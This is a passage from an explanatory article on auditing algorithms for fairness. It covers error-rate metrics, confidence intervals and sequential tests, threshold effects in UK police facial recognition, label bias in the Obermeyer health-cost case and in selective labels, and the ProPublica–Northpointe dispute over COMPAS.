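Two error rates for six groups make twelve figures, and many people want a single summary figure. Fairlearn offers a difference, which is the highest group's rate minus the lowest, and a ratio, which is the lowest divided by the highest. For the tax tool's flag rates, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5. For equalised odds, Fairlearn computes the differences in TPR and FPR separately and returns the larger. Here the TPR difference is 0 and the FPR difference is 12.5 points, so it returns 12.5. The equalised odds ratio is 0.375.

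A reader who sees only "12.5 points" can't know whether the tool audits too many honest people or misses too many errors, or which group it treats worse. With six groups, the figure depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so it could be the same whether the tool treats one group badly or three. Differences and ratios can also give opposite impressions. Rates of 1% and 4% differ by 3 points, as do rates of 46% and 49%, but the ratios are 0.25 and 0.94.

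Many people then apply the four-fifths rule to the ratio of flag rates and call anything above 0.8 fair. Fairlearn's developers write that the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law.

A single number also does not show how little data it may be based on. In the documentation's worked example, with 18 people in three groups, the equalised odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. Recomputing it group by group shows that the result depends on three people. The classifier flags both people with negative labels in one group and does not flag the only person with a negative label in another. The software would also return 1.0 if there were a million people in place of each of these three.

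### How precise the rates are

The office's returns are a sample, and another 2,000 would have given somewhat different rates. Suppose the tool flags shares *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ of the honest returns in groups A and B, and the test contains *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ honest returns. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

SE = √( *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)/*n*ₐ + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ)/*n*ᵦ ).

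For the tax tool, the standard error of the FPR gap is √(0.075 × 0.925/800 + 0.2 × 0.8/600), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples. The 12.5-point gap therefore has an interval of about 8.8 to 16.2 points. With a tenth of the data and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 24 points, too wide for the office to tell whether the gap is trivial or very large.

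The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the rate's denominator, not on the size of the whole test. The FNRs here are computed only from returns that contain errors, 200 in group A and 400 in group B. The measured gap is zero, but its interval runs from −7.8 to +7.8 points, so the tool passes on equal opportunity even though the real gap could be several points in either direction. If only 2% of group A's returns contained errors, a test of 1,000 returns would include just 20 for estimating the FNR.

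An office can turn the formula round to plan its test. To estimate a gap to within a margin *m*, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × ( *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ) ) / *m*²

relevant cases from each group. For the FPR gap and a margin of 2 points, that is about 2,200 honest returns from each group. Since 80% of group A's returns and 60% of group B's are honest, the office would need about 2,750 returns from A and 3,670 from B. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

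The formula doesn't cover ratios or worst gaps, but the bootstrap does. The tester draws 1,000 returns at random from group A's 1,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester does the same for group B, then recomputes the ratio or worst gap. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If some taxpayers contributed several returns, the tester should draw taxpayers instead of returns, because one person's returns tend to resemble each other and contain less information than the same number from different people.

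The bootstrap fails when a group has no errors, because every redrawn sample will also have none. If a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, since at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5%. For example, if there are no false positives among 60 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Comparing many groups can produce chance findings, just as testing many job positions can. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% cut-off, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. According to Fairlearn, dividing people into finer groups makes this worse because it shrinks the samples and multiplies the comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduces false alarms but also misses more real gaps.

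### Why a small test is easy to pass

If the office had tested only 100 returns and found the same rates, the tool would have flagged 3 of 40 honest returns in group A and 6 of 30 in group B. The gap would still be 12.5 points, but its interval would run from roughly −4 to 29. The office could truthfully report that it had found "no statistically significant difference", but a test this small could easily give that result even if the tool needlessly audits group B far more often than group A.

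An organisation that wants evidence of parity has to choose in advance the largest gap it would tolerate, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With a tolerance of 5 points, the tax office would have to test more returns before it could declare its FNRs equal, because the interval extends to almost 8 points even though the measured rates are identical.

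Outside auditors often can't choose a sample size in advance, because they pay for each query to a system and want to stop once the answer is clear. If they ran an ordinary significance test after every query and stopped at the first significant result, each test would add another chance of a false positive. Sequential methods, which the statistician Abraham Wald pioneered in the 1940s, are designed for repeated testing.

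Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, apply this approach to demographic parity and equal opportunity. After each query, the auditor calculates

Λ = log( highest likelihood with a gap above the tolerance / highest likelihood with a gap within it ),

where the likelihood is the probability of the observed results under a given pair of rates. If Λ rises past an upper boundary, the auditor declares a violation, and if it falls past a lower one, compliance. If the queries run out first, the audit is inconclusive.

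The tax tool's observed flag rates of 20% and 40% fit the results best. If the tolerance is a gap of 10 points, the best-fitting rates within it are 24.5% and 34.5%. The full results are over 200,000 times more probable under the observed rates than under these. Wald's classical boundary for error rates of 5% is 19, so the auditor can stop testing. With a tenth of the data, the results are only 3.4 times more probable, so the auditor would have to continue.

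In Pitsiorlas and colleagues' experiments, audits of models whose gaps were close to the tolerance often ended without a verdict. Testing equal opportunity took more data than testing demographic parity because only people with positive labels count towards it. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes saved many queries, but helped little in borderline cases. The researchers don't claim exact error guarantees for their boundaries. Their verdicts apply to the pool of cases they drew from, so an unrepresentative pool can still mislead the auditor.

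### How the gap moves with the threshold

If the office lowers its threshold, the tool will flag more returns in each group, so the FPRs rise and the FNRs fall, usually by different amounts for different groups. The gap in FPRs is zero if the tool flags nobody or everybody. In between, it can be almost any size, so a fairness result without a threshold is close to meaningless.

A well-documented example is the software British police use to search the Police National Database for an unknown suspect's face, perhaps taken from a shop camera or a doorbell. The software gives each stored image a similarity score and can return as candidates only those above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this software, police run about 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million images of people they have held in custody.

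In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's facial recognition software with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The software searched a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from six combinations of sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned that picture. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any candidate returned was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned a candidate.

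| Threshold | True positives, everyone | False positives: White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

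At a threshold of 0.90 there are no false positives, but the software misses more people whose picture is there. It finds 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. At 0.80 it finds nearly everyone, and the inequality is in the false positives. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the difference between the Black and white false positive rates from 5.5 points to 39, but reduces their ratio from well over 100 to about 4. The same change could therefore be reported as a large increase in inequality using the difference, or as a large decrease using the ratio.

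The ratios at 0.80 are also based on very little data. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, which suggests that all of the false matches came from a single volunteer. One more such volunteer, or one fewer, would change the ratio drastically. The difference in rates is much more reliable. The National Physical Laboratory's standard errors give a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points for the gap between Black and white women at this threshold. Those standard errors are larger than 3,914 independent searches would give, presumably because the scientists allowed for having several photographs of each person. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered it unnecessary, but the gaps they found in false positives by sex, ethnicity and age, and between Black women and Black men, would all survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

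In these searches, a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two usually have the same sex and ethnicity, so the results depend on whose pictures the police submit as well as on the software. The scientists calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted pictures followed the pattern of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates. White men account for 69% of the arrests but would be 29% of those candidates.

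### A higher threshold, briefly

The Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

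That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches only from 99% to 92%. If the same held in real searches, most of the lost results would have been wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp, and a blurred picture from a street camera gets a lower score even when the match is right, so the police may have lost many true matches too. To find out, someone would have to check what became of the candidates whose scores fell between the old threshold and the new one.

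The public doesn't know the current threshold, because the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office has said that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if their picture is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the large gaps in false positives appear. Officials said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". They also pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every match, and that police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. The laboratory did not test whether those human checks remove the bias.

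The public and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about the results until the end of 2025. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it had learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

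### Testing the replacement before its use

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and this time it commissioned a test before the police started using it. The National Physical Laboratory repeated the searches with the same volunteers for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The highest score for a wrong candidate was 3,051, and the lowest score for a right one was 3,981. (The two companies' scores are on different scales.) With any threshold between those values, the software made no mistakes, so there was no gap between groups.

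Outside that range the gaps returned. At a threshold of 7,727 the software found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. At 2,010 it returned false matches for 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% of searches for white women. The test comparing all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a *p*-value of 0.068, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Under the laboratory's rules, a system is equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so on sex and ethnicity the software would pass even at this threshold. A direct comparison of Black and white women gives a difference of 5.9 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 11. Picking the widest of fifteen possible pairs tends to exaggerate the gap, but the result is hardly evidence that the software treats the groups equally.

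The Home Office does not need that rule if it uses a threshold in the error-free range. But the test included only 60 Black women. If each counts as one observation, finding no false matches is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. The wide gap between the scores of correct and incorrect matches suggests that the true rate is much lower, at least for photographs like these. Police photographs are often of lower quality, which lowers the scores of correct matches and may tempt forces to lower the threshold. The police database is also about a hundred times as large as the laboratory's, and each extra image adds a chance of finding a lookalike. A Home Office spokesperson nonetheless told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning the threshold on which that result depends. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test is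 more careful and includes a commitment to monitor how fairly the system works in use.

In *Police*, another written answer, Jones (2026) said in March that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The government had committed £26 million to the new system, and police were due to test it in operation before any decision on a wider launch. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposed a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

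Later that month, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage. The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks that the Home Office relies on. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted on a match without enough further enquiries.

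## Checking whether past decisions have distorted the labels

The National Physical Laboratory knew the right answer to each of its face searches because its scientists controlled which photographs of the volunteers were in the database. A tax office rarely has that certainty because its labels are what its auditors recorded. Every rate in the tax example except the flag rate is calculated as if those records were correct.

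A tool can therefore get a perfect score by copying a biased decision-maker. Suppose past auditors recorded errors on many honest returns from group B, and the tool reproduces their verdicts exactly. Measured against those verdicts, its FPR and FNR are zero in both groups and its PPV is 100%, so it passes equalised odds and predictive parity. Comparing flag rates would still show a gap between the groups, but it wouldn't show what caused the gap.

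Label bias means that labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Some biased labels record an unfair judgement. Others accurately record a convenient proxy for what the organisation wants to know, such as a cost or an arrest, but the proxy is less reliable for one group. Even correct labels can mislead a tester if past decisions determined which cases received a label.

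### Labels that record a biased judgement

Suppose 100 of the 400 recorded errors in group B were really honest returns, perhaps because auditors counted unanswered letters as errors. Suppose also that the tool flagged these 100 at the same 70% rate as the other recorded errors, as it might if it had learned the auditors' habit. Group B then has 700 honest returns instead of 600, and the tool flagged 190 of them (the original 120 plus 70). The other 300 returns contained real errors, and the tool flagged 210 of those.

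| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, if the tool flags the 100 at 70% | Group B, if the tool flags the 100 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns with errors | 200 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| FPR | 7.5% | 20% | 190/700 = 27% | 140/700 = 20% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% | 90/300 = 30% | 40/300 = 13% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 210/400 = 52.5% | 260/400 = 65% |
| Flag rate | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The tool only appeared to satisfy predictive parity. Nearly half of the audits it triggers in group B would find nothing wrong, compared with 30% in group A. An honest taxpayer in group B is 3.6 times as likely to be audited as one in group A, rather than the 2.7 times first calculated. Calibration fails too, because a score that matches the recorded errors overstates the real risk in group B by a third on average. The equal opportunity result still holds, but only because the tool flagged taxpayers with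 wrong labels at the same rate as those with correct labels.

The last column shows a tool that didn't learn the auditors' habit and flagged the 100 returns as often as other honest returns in group B. The measured FPR is then correct, and the tool catches more of group B's real errors than the test suggests. However, a tool trained on the same auditors' records is likely to learn their habit.

Extra data can make the effects of distorted labels worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions the common view that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have. For example, if auditors were quicker to record errors in one district, knowing the district helps to predict recorded errors. Adding the district to the tool's data improves its measured accuracy but may make it worse at finding real errors.

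### A health tool that predicted cost

The best-known case of a misleading stand-in is software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the software predicted patients' future costs rather than how ill they would be. Costs are easy to get from insurance claims, and sicker patients usually cost more.

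Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. The tool looked fair when checked against its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, and the figures were also close at higher scores. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed bias against Black patients either. They were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients.

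The researchers found the bias by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than white patients with the same score. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so even an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate their needs. The researchers suggest that their costs are lower because poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system all reduce the care they receive.

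To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it came from swapping patients whose illnesses the researchers already knew. A real tool has to predict those illnesses. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different labels, the changes were smaller, though still large:

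| Label used in training | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients with similar scores at random.

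The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Since then, several groups have asked developers to justify their choice of label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, calls for those who publish health data to state who decided on the labels and how, and to identify any that rely on proxies or personal discretion.

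These questions are necessary because ordinary technical checks can miss the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit which starts after an organisation has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy.

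### Outcomes that nobody observed

Courts have selective labels, as Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them before trial, so nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Similarly, lenders don't learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

A tester can still compare selection rates, but false positive and false negative rates are less trustworthy because people with known outcomes may differ from everyone else, and may differ more in one group than in another. Calibration is more reliable. If earlier decision-makers used only facts that the tool also uses, people with the same facts will have positive outcomes at the same rate whether or not those outcomes were observed, so a score that matches this rate for people with known outcomes will also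 match it for the rest. This reasoning fails if a judge also reacted to something unrecorded, such as a defendant's behaviour in court.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how an organisation can equalise error rates on its records and still treat groups unequally. In an invented example, a lender has two groups of applicants, A and B, each with 100 people who would repay a loan. In each group, 50 of these people look strong on paper and 50 look average. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in group A, but only the 50 strong ones and 10 of the average ones in group B. It therefore has repayment records for 100 good borrowers in A and 60 in B.

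A new tool that approves only the strong-looking applicants would accept half of the good borrowers in each group. On the lender's records, however, its true positive rate is 50% in A and 50/60, or 83%, in B, so a tester would conclude that it favours group B. If the lender then raised group B's threshold until the recorded rates matched, the tool would accept 30 of the 60 recorded good borrowers in B. It would reject the 40 good borrowers with no records, because they look weaker on paper. The test would show 50% for both groups, but the real rates would be 50% in A and 30 out of 100, or 30%, in B.

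Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the gap that remains. They prove that, under certain conditions, it harms the group that the earlier decisions harmed. In the lender's case, past staff approved average-looking applicants in group A but mostly rejected those in group B.

The invented tax office could have a similar problem with its FPRs. If auditors opened group A's returns only on strong suspicion but group B's on slight suspicion, the honest returns from group A in the test would look unusually suspicious. Group A's measured FPR of 7.5% would be too high by a larger factor than group B's 20%, and the real ratio between the groups would be greater than 2.7.

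Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops from New York's stop-and-frisk policing to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon. They adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people stopped in every racial group. They estimated that if police used it on the city's whole population, it would still target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

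To make this estimate, they reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and precinct. This assumes that the people police stopped resemble others of the same race in the same precinct, even in the behaviour that officers gave as grounds for suspicion. That is hard to believe, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the estimate shows that a model with equal error rates among the people police stopped could have unequal error rates across the city's whole population.

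### Finding out what the missing labels would say

A tax office can address distorted labels directly by auditing returns at random, and a lender can do something similar by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some of those loans will go bad, but the lender will learn how often such applicants repay.

A court can't release dangerous defendants to improve its data, so Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose court staff assign cases at random, giving two judges 1,000 similar defendants each. One judge releases 900 and the other 800. A tester starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes the court knows, and removes the 100 with the highest risk scores, as if the tool had detained them. The tester then counts how many of the remaining 800 failed to return to court and compares that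 with the number who failed to return among the stricter judge's 800.

This works even if the judges saw things that the data omit. It can't show what the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have done if released, and comparing each group separately requires enough defendants from that group before each judge. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods for estimating a system's performance from such records. Their developers have tried these methods on criminal justice data.

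### Relabelling a sample and comparing outcomes

Collecting more of the same records won't show whether the existing labels are wrong. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, because a difference between groups could come from biased labels or from real differences between the people. It suggests examining a subset of cases more closely, comparing the labels with other outcomes or, for some biases, running a specially designed study.

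A tax office could have experienced auditors re-examine a random sample of the test returns from each group. The sample should include returns with and without recorded errors, both flagged and unflagged. The auditors should not see the taxpayer's group or the first auditor's verdict. Suppose they re-examine 100 of group B's 400 returns with recorded errors and find that 25 were honest. The 95% interval for the share of wrong labels is then about 17% to 33%. If the tool flagged rightly and wrongly labeled returns equally often, group B's PPV is between 47% and 58%. If the same check confirms group A's labels, re-examining 100 of group B's returns would be enough to show that predictive parity fails.

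Auditors who recheck past cases can't always be kept from knowing a taxpayer's group, because a name, an address or even a type of income may reveal it. They may also share the habits of the auditors whose work they are checking. If the original auditor recorded an error because a letter went unanswered, someone has to reach the taxpayer to find out whether the error was real, since rereading the file won't show that.

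The office can also take people with equal scores and compare them on some other outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. It might look at how much unpaid tax it eventually collected, or how often taxpayers overturned the auditor's finding on appeal. If group B wins many more appeals at the same score, its labels are probably less reliable. Fewer appeals would prove little, because people who can't afford an adviser may pay a bill they don't owe. Every outcome has some weakness like this, so the office should look for several with different weaknesses.

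### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can learn which metrics reveal label bias by adding a known amount of it to the training data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative in seven datasets. They left the test labels unchanged to see the real effect. For comparison, they also trained models without the disadvantaged group's data. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons.

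| What the model predicts, and the groups | No labels changed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | Group left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, men and women | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS data), white and Black people | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

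In income prediction, mislabelling a fifth of the high-income women did as much damage as having no women in the training data. Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group to close a gap may therefore achieve nothing if the new labels have the same bias.

The wrong labels did more harm in the last two rows than the small gaps suggest, and a tester who looked only at the gap between groups would miss much of it. In the income and X-ray data, a model could easily infer a person's sex from the other inputs, so the wrong labels mainly lowered the true positive rate for women. In the COMPAS and employment data, ethnicity was much harder to infer from the inputs, so the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too.

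Ceccon and colleagues had trustworthy test labels, at least in the sense that they had not altered them. Most organisations test on the same kind of labels they train on, which can give badly misleading results. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, worked with software that traces the outline of an object in an image, such as a face or a tumour. In a set of photographs, they shrank the correct outlines for some of the women but none of the men. They measured accuracy as the area where the software's outline and the label overlap, divided by the total area the two cover.

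When Parikh and colleagues raised the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original outlines. They call this the "biased ruler effect". A developer with only the altered labels would have reported the smaller gap as an improvement.

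They also tested a way to look for label bias without correct labels. The method trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and lists the labels that differ from the model's confident predictions. When half of the women's outlines were wrong, the method flagged 15.0% of the labels for women and about 3% of those for men. When all of the women's outlines were wrong, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw the smaller outlines. A tax office could use the same method to find doubtful audit results. It might well catch a few careless auditors, but it would be much less likely to catch a prejudice that all the auditors shared.

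Other detection methods need similar caution. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimate how much each training case contributed to a model's mistakes. They used this to pick out labels they had deliberately changed in sets of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether the model's scores separate positive from negative cases less well in one group, since wrong labels make the cases harder to separate. But the separation may also be worse because that group's outcomes are harder to predict.

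### How much label error would overturn the result

An organisation that can't correct its labels can at least calculate how wrong they would have to be to change its conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out the limits for positive cases that someone has wrongly labelled negative. Suppose a group contains *h* of these hidden positives. If the tool flagged all of them, they are among its apparent false positives. If it flagged none, they are among its apparent true negatives. The true FPR therefore lies between

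(FP − *h*) / (FP + TN − *h*) and FP / (FP + TN − *h*),

as long as *h* is no larger than FP or TN. By the same reasoning, the true FNR lies between FN / (FN + TP + *h*) and (FN + *h*) / (FN + TP + *h*), and the true PPV between TP / (TP + FP) and (TP + *h*) / (TP + FP).

Fogliato and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to COMPAS. Its usual label is rearrest, which misses offences that never lead to an arrest. The score had appeared equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants, but they found that 20 white defendants who had reoffended without being caught would be enough to reverse that finding if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. That is a contrived worst case, but the number needed rose only to 30 when they required that at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score had escaped arrest.

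Label error can also make a score look biased when it isn't. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a score that Fogliato and colleagues built seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. The score would be well calibrated if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders in the data, had avoided arrest.

The invented tax office can do the same with its own results, which show that the tool flags 20% of honest returns in group B and 7.5% in group A. The calculations below assume that group A's labels are right. If auditors wrongly recorded errors on honest returns in group B, the true figure for B is still at least 16.7%, however many of these labels are wrong. It would be 16.7% if all 120 unflagged returns with recorded errors were actually honest. If auditors instead missed real errors in group B, the gap would disappear only if at least 82 of the 120 flagged returns that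 they recorded as honest contained errors.

The finding of predictive parity is much more sensitive to label errors. If 29 of the 400 errors recorded for group B were not really errors, and the tool flagged those cases at its usual 70% rate, group B's PPV drops to 65%, five points below group A's. The office can be fairly confident that its tool burdens honest people in group B more, but it should not announce that audits are equally productive in both groups until someone has rechecked a sample of the labels.

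## Why the fairness criteria conflict

The tax office can recheck labels to find out how often its tool is actually wrong, but this won't make the tool pass every fairness test. When two groups have different base rates, a tool that satisfies one criterion usually has to fail another, even if every label is correct. Researchers had shown this for school and job tests by the 1970s, according to Matsui Smola and Smola's *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The conflict became widely known only after 2016, when two sides in a dispute over COMPAS analysed the same court records and reached opposite conclusions.

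### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores with what the defendants did next.

They obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high risk, and the journalists treated both as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

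| | New arrest, flagged | New arrest, not flagged | No new arrest, flagged | No new arrest, not flagged | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 532 | 805 | 990 | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants | 505 | 461 | 349 | 1,139 | 23% | 48% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have a low score. The journalists concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

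Northpointe instead looked at the people with a medium or high score. Of these, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flagged defendant's chance of rearrest was roughly the same in both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both. According to ProPublica, Northpointe dismissed the figures on wrong predictions, saying they were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". That argument has some force, because a judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. However, defendants who won't reoffend have an obvious interest in how often the software flags people like them.

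Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the scores. They applied the standards that psychologists use to check educational tests for bias to 5,278 of the defendants. If you pick one person with a new arrest and one without, the chance that the first has the higher score was 70% for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants. People in the same risk category had new arrests at similar rates:

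| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 35% | 56% | 75% |
| White defendants | 29% | 53% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues found no evidence of racial bias. For people of the same age, sex and score, knowing their race did not significantly improve the prediction.

They also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the FPRs fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while the FNRs rose to 62% and 80%. They called this a somewhat different pattern, but it hardly supports their argument, because the ratio of the FPRs grows from 1.9 to 2.9 even though the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9.

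Their more serious objection is that Northpointe designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. But this is at least as much a criticism of the county that used the scores this way as of the journalists who tested them.

### An error in the data

Both sides had relied on a flawed data set. Barenstein (2019) noticed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 had a full two years of records. ProPublica correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept 998 who did have one, which made reoffending look more common than it was.

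| | Black, as published | White, as published | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The correction doesn't change the FPRs, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The FNRs barely change, because the 998 people had scores similar to those of other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

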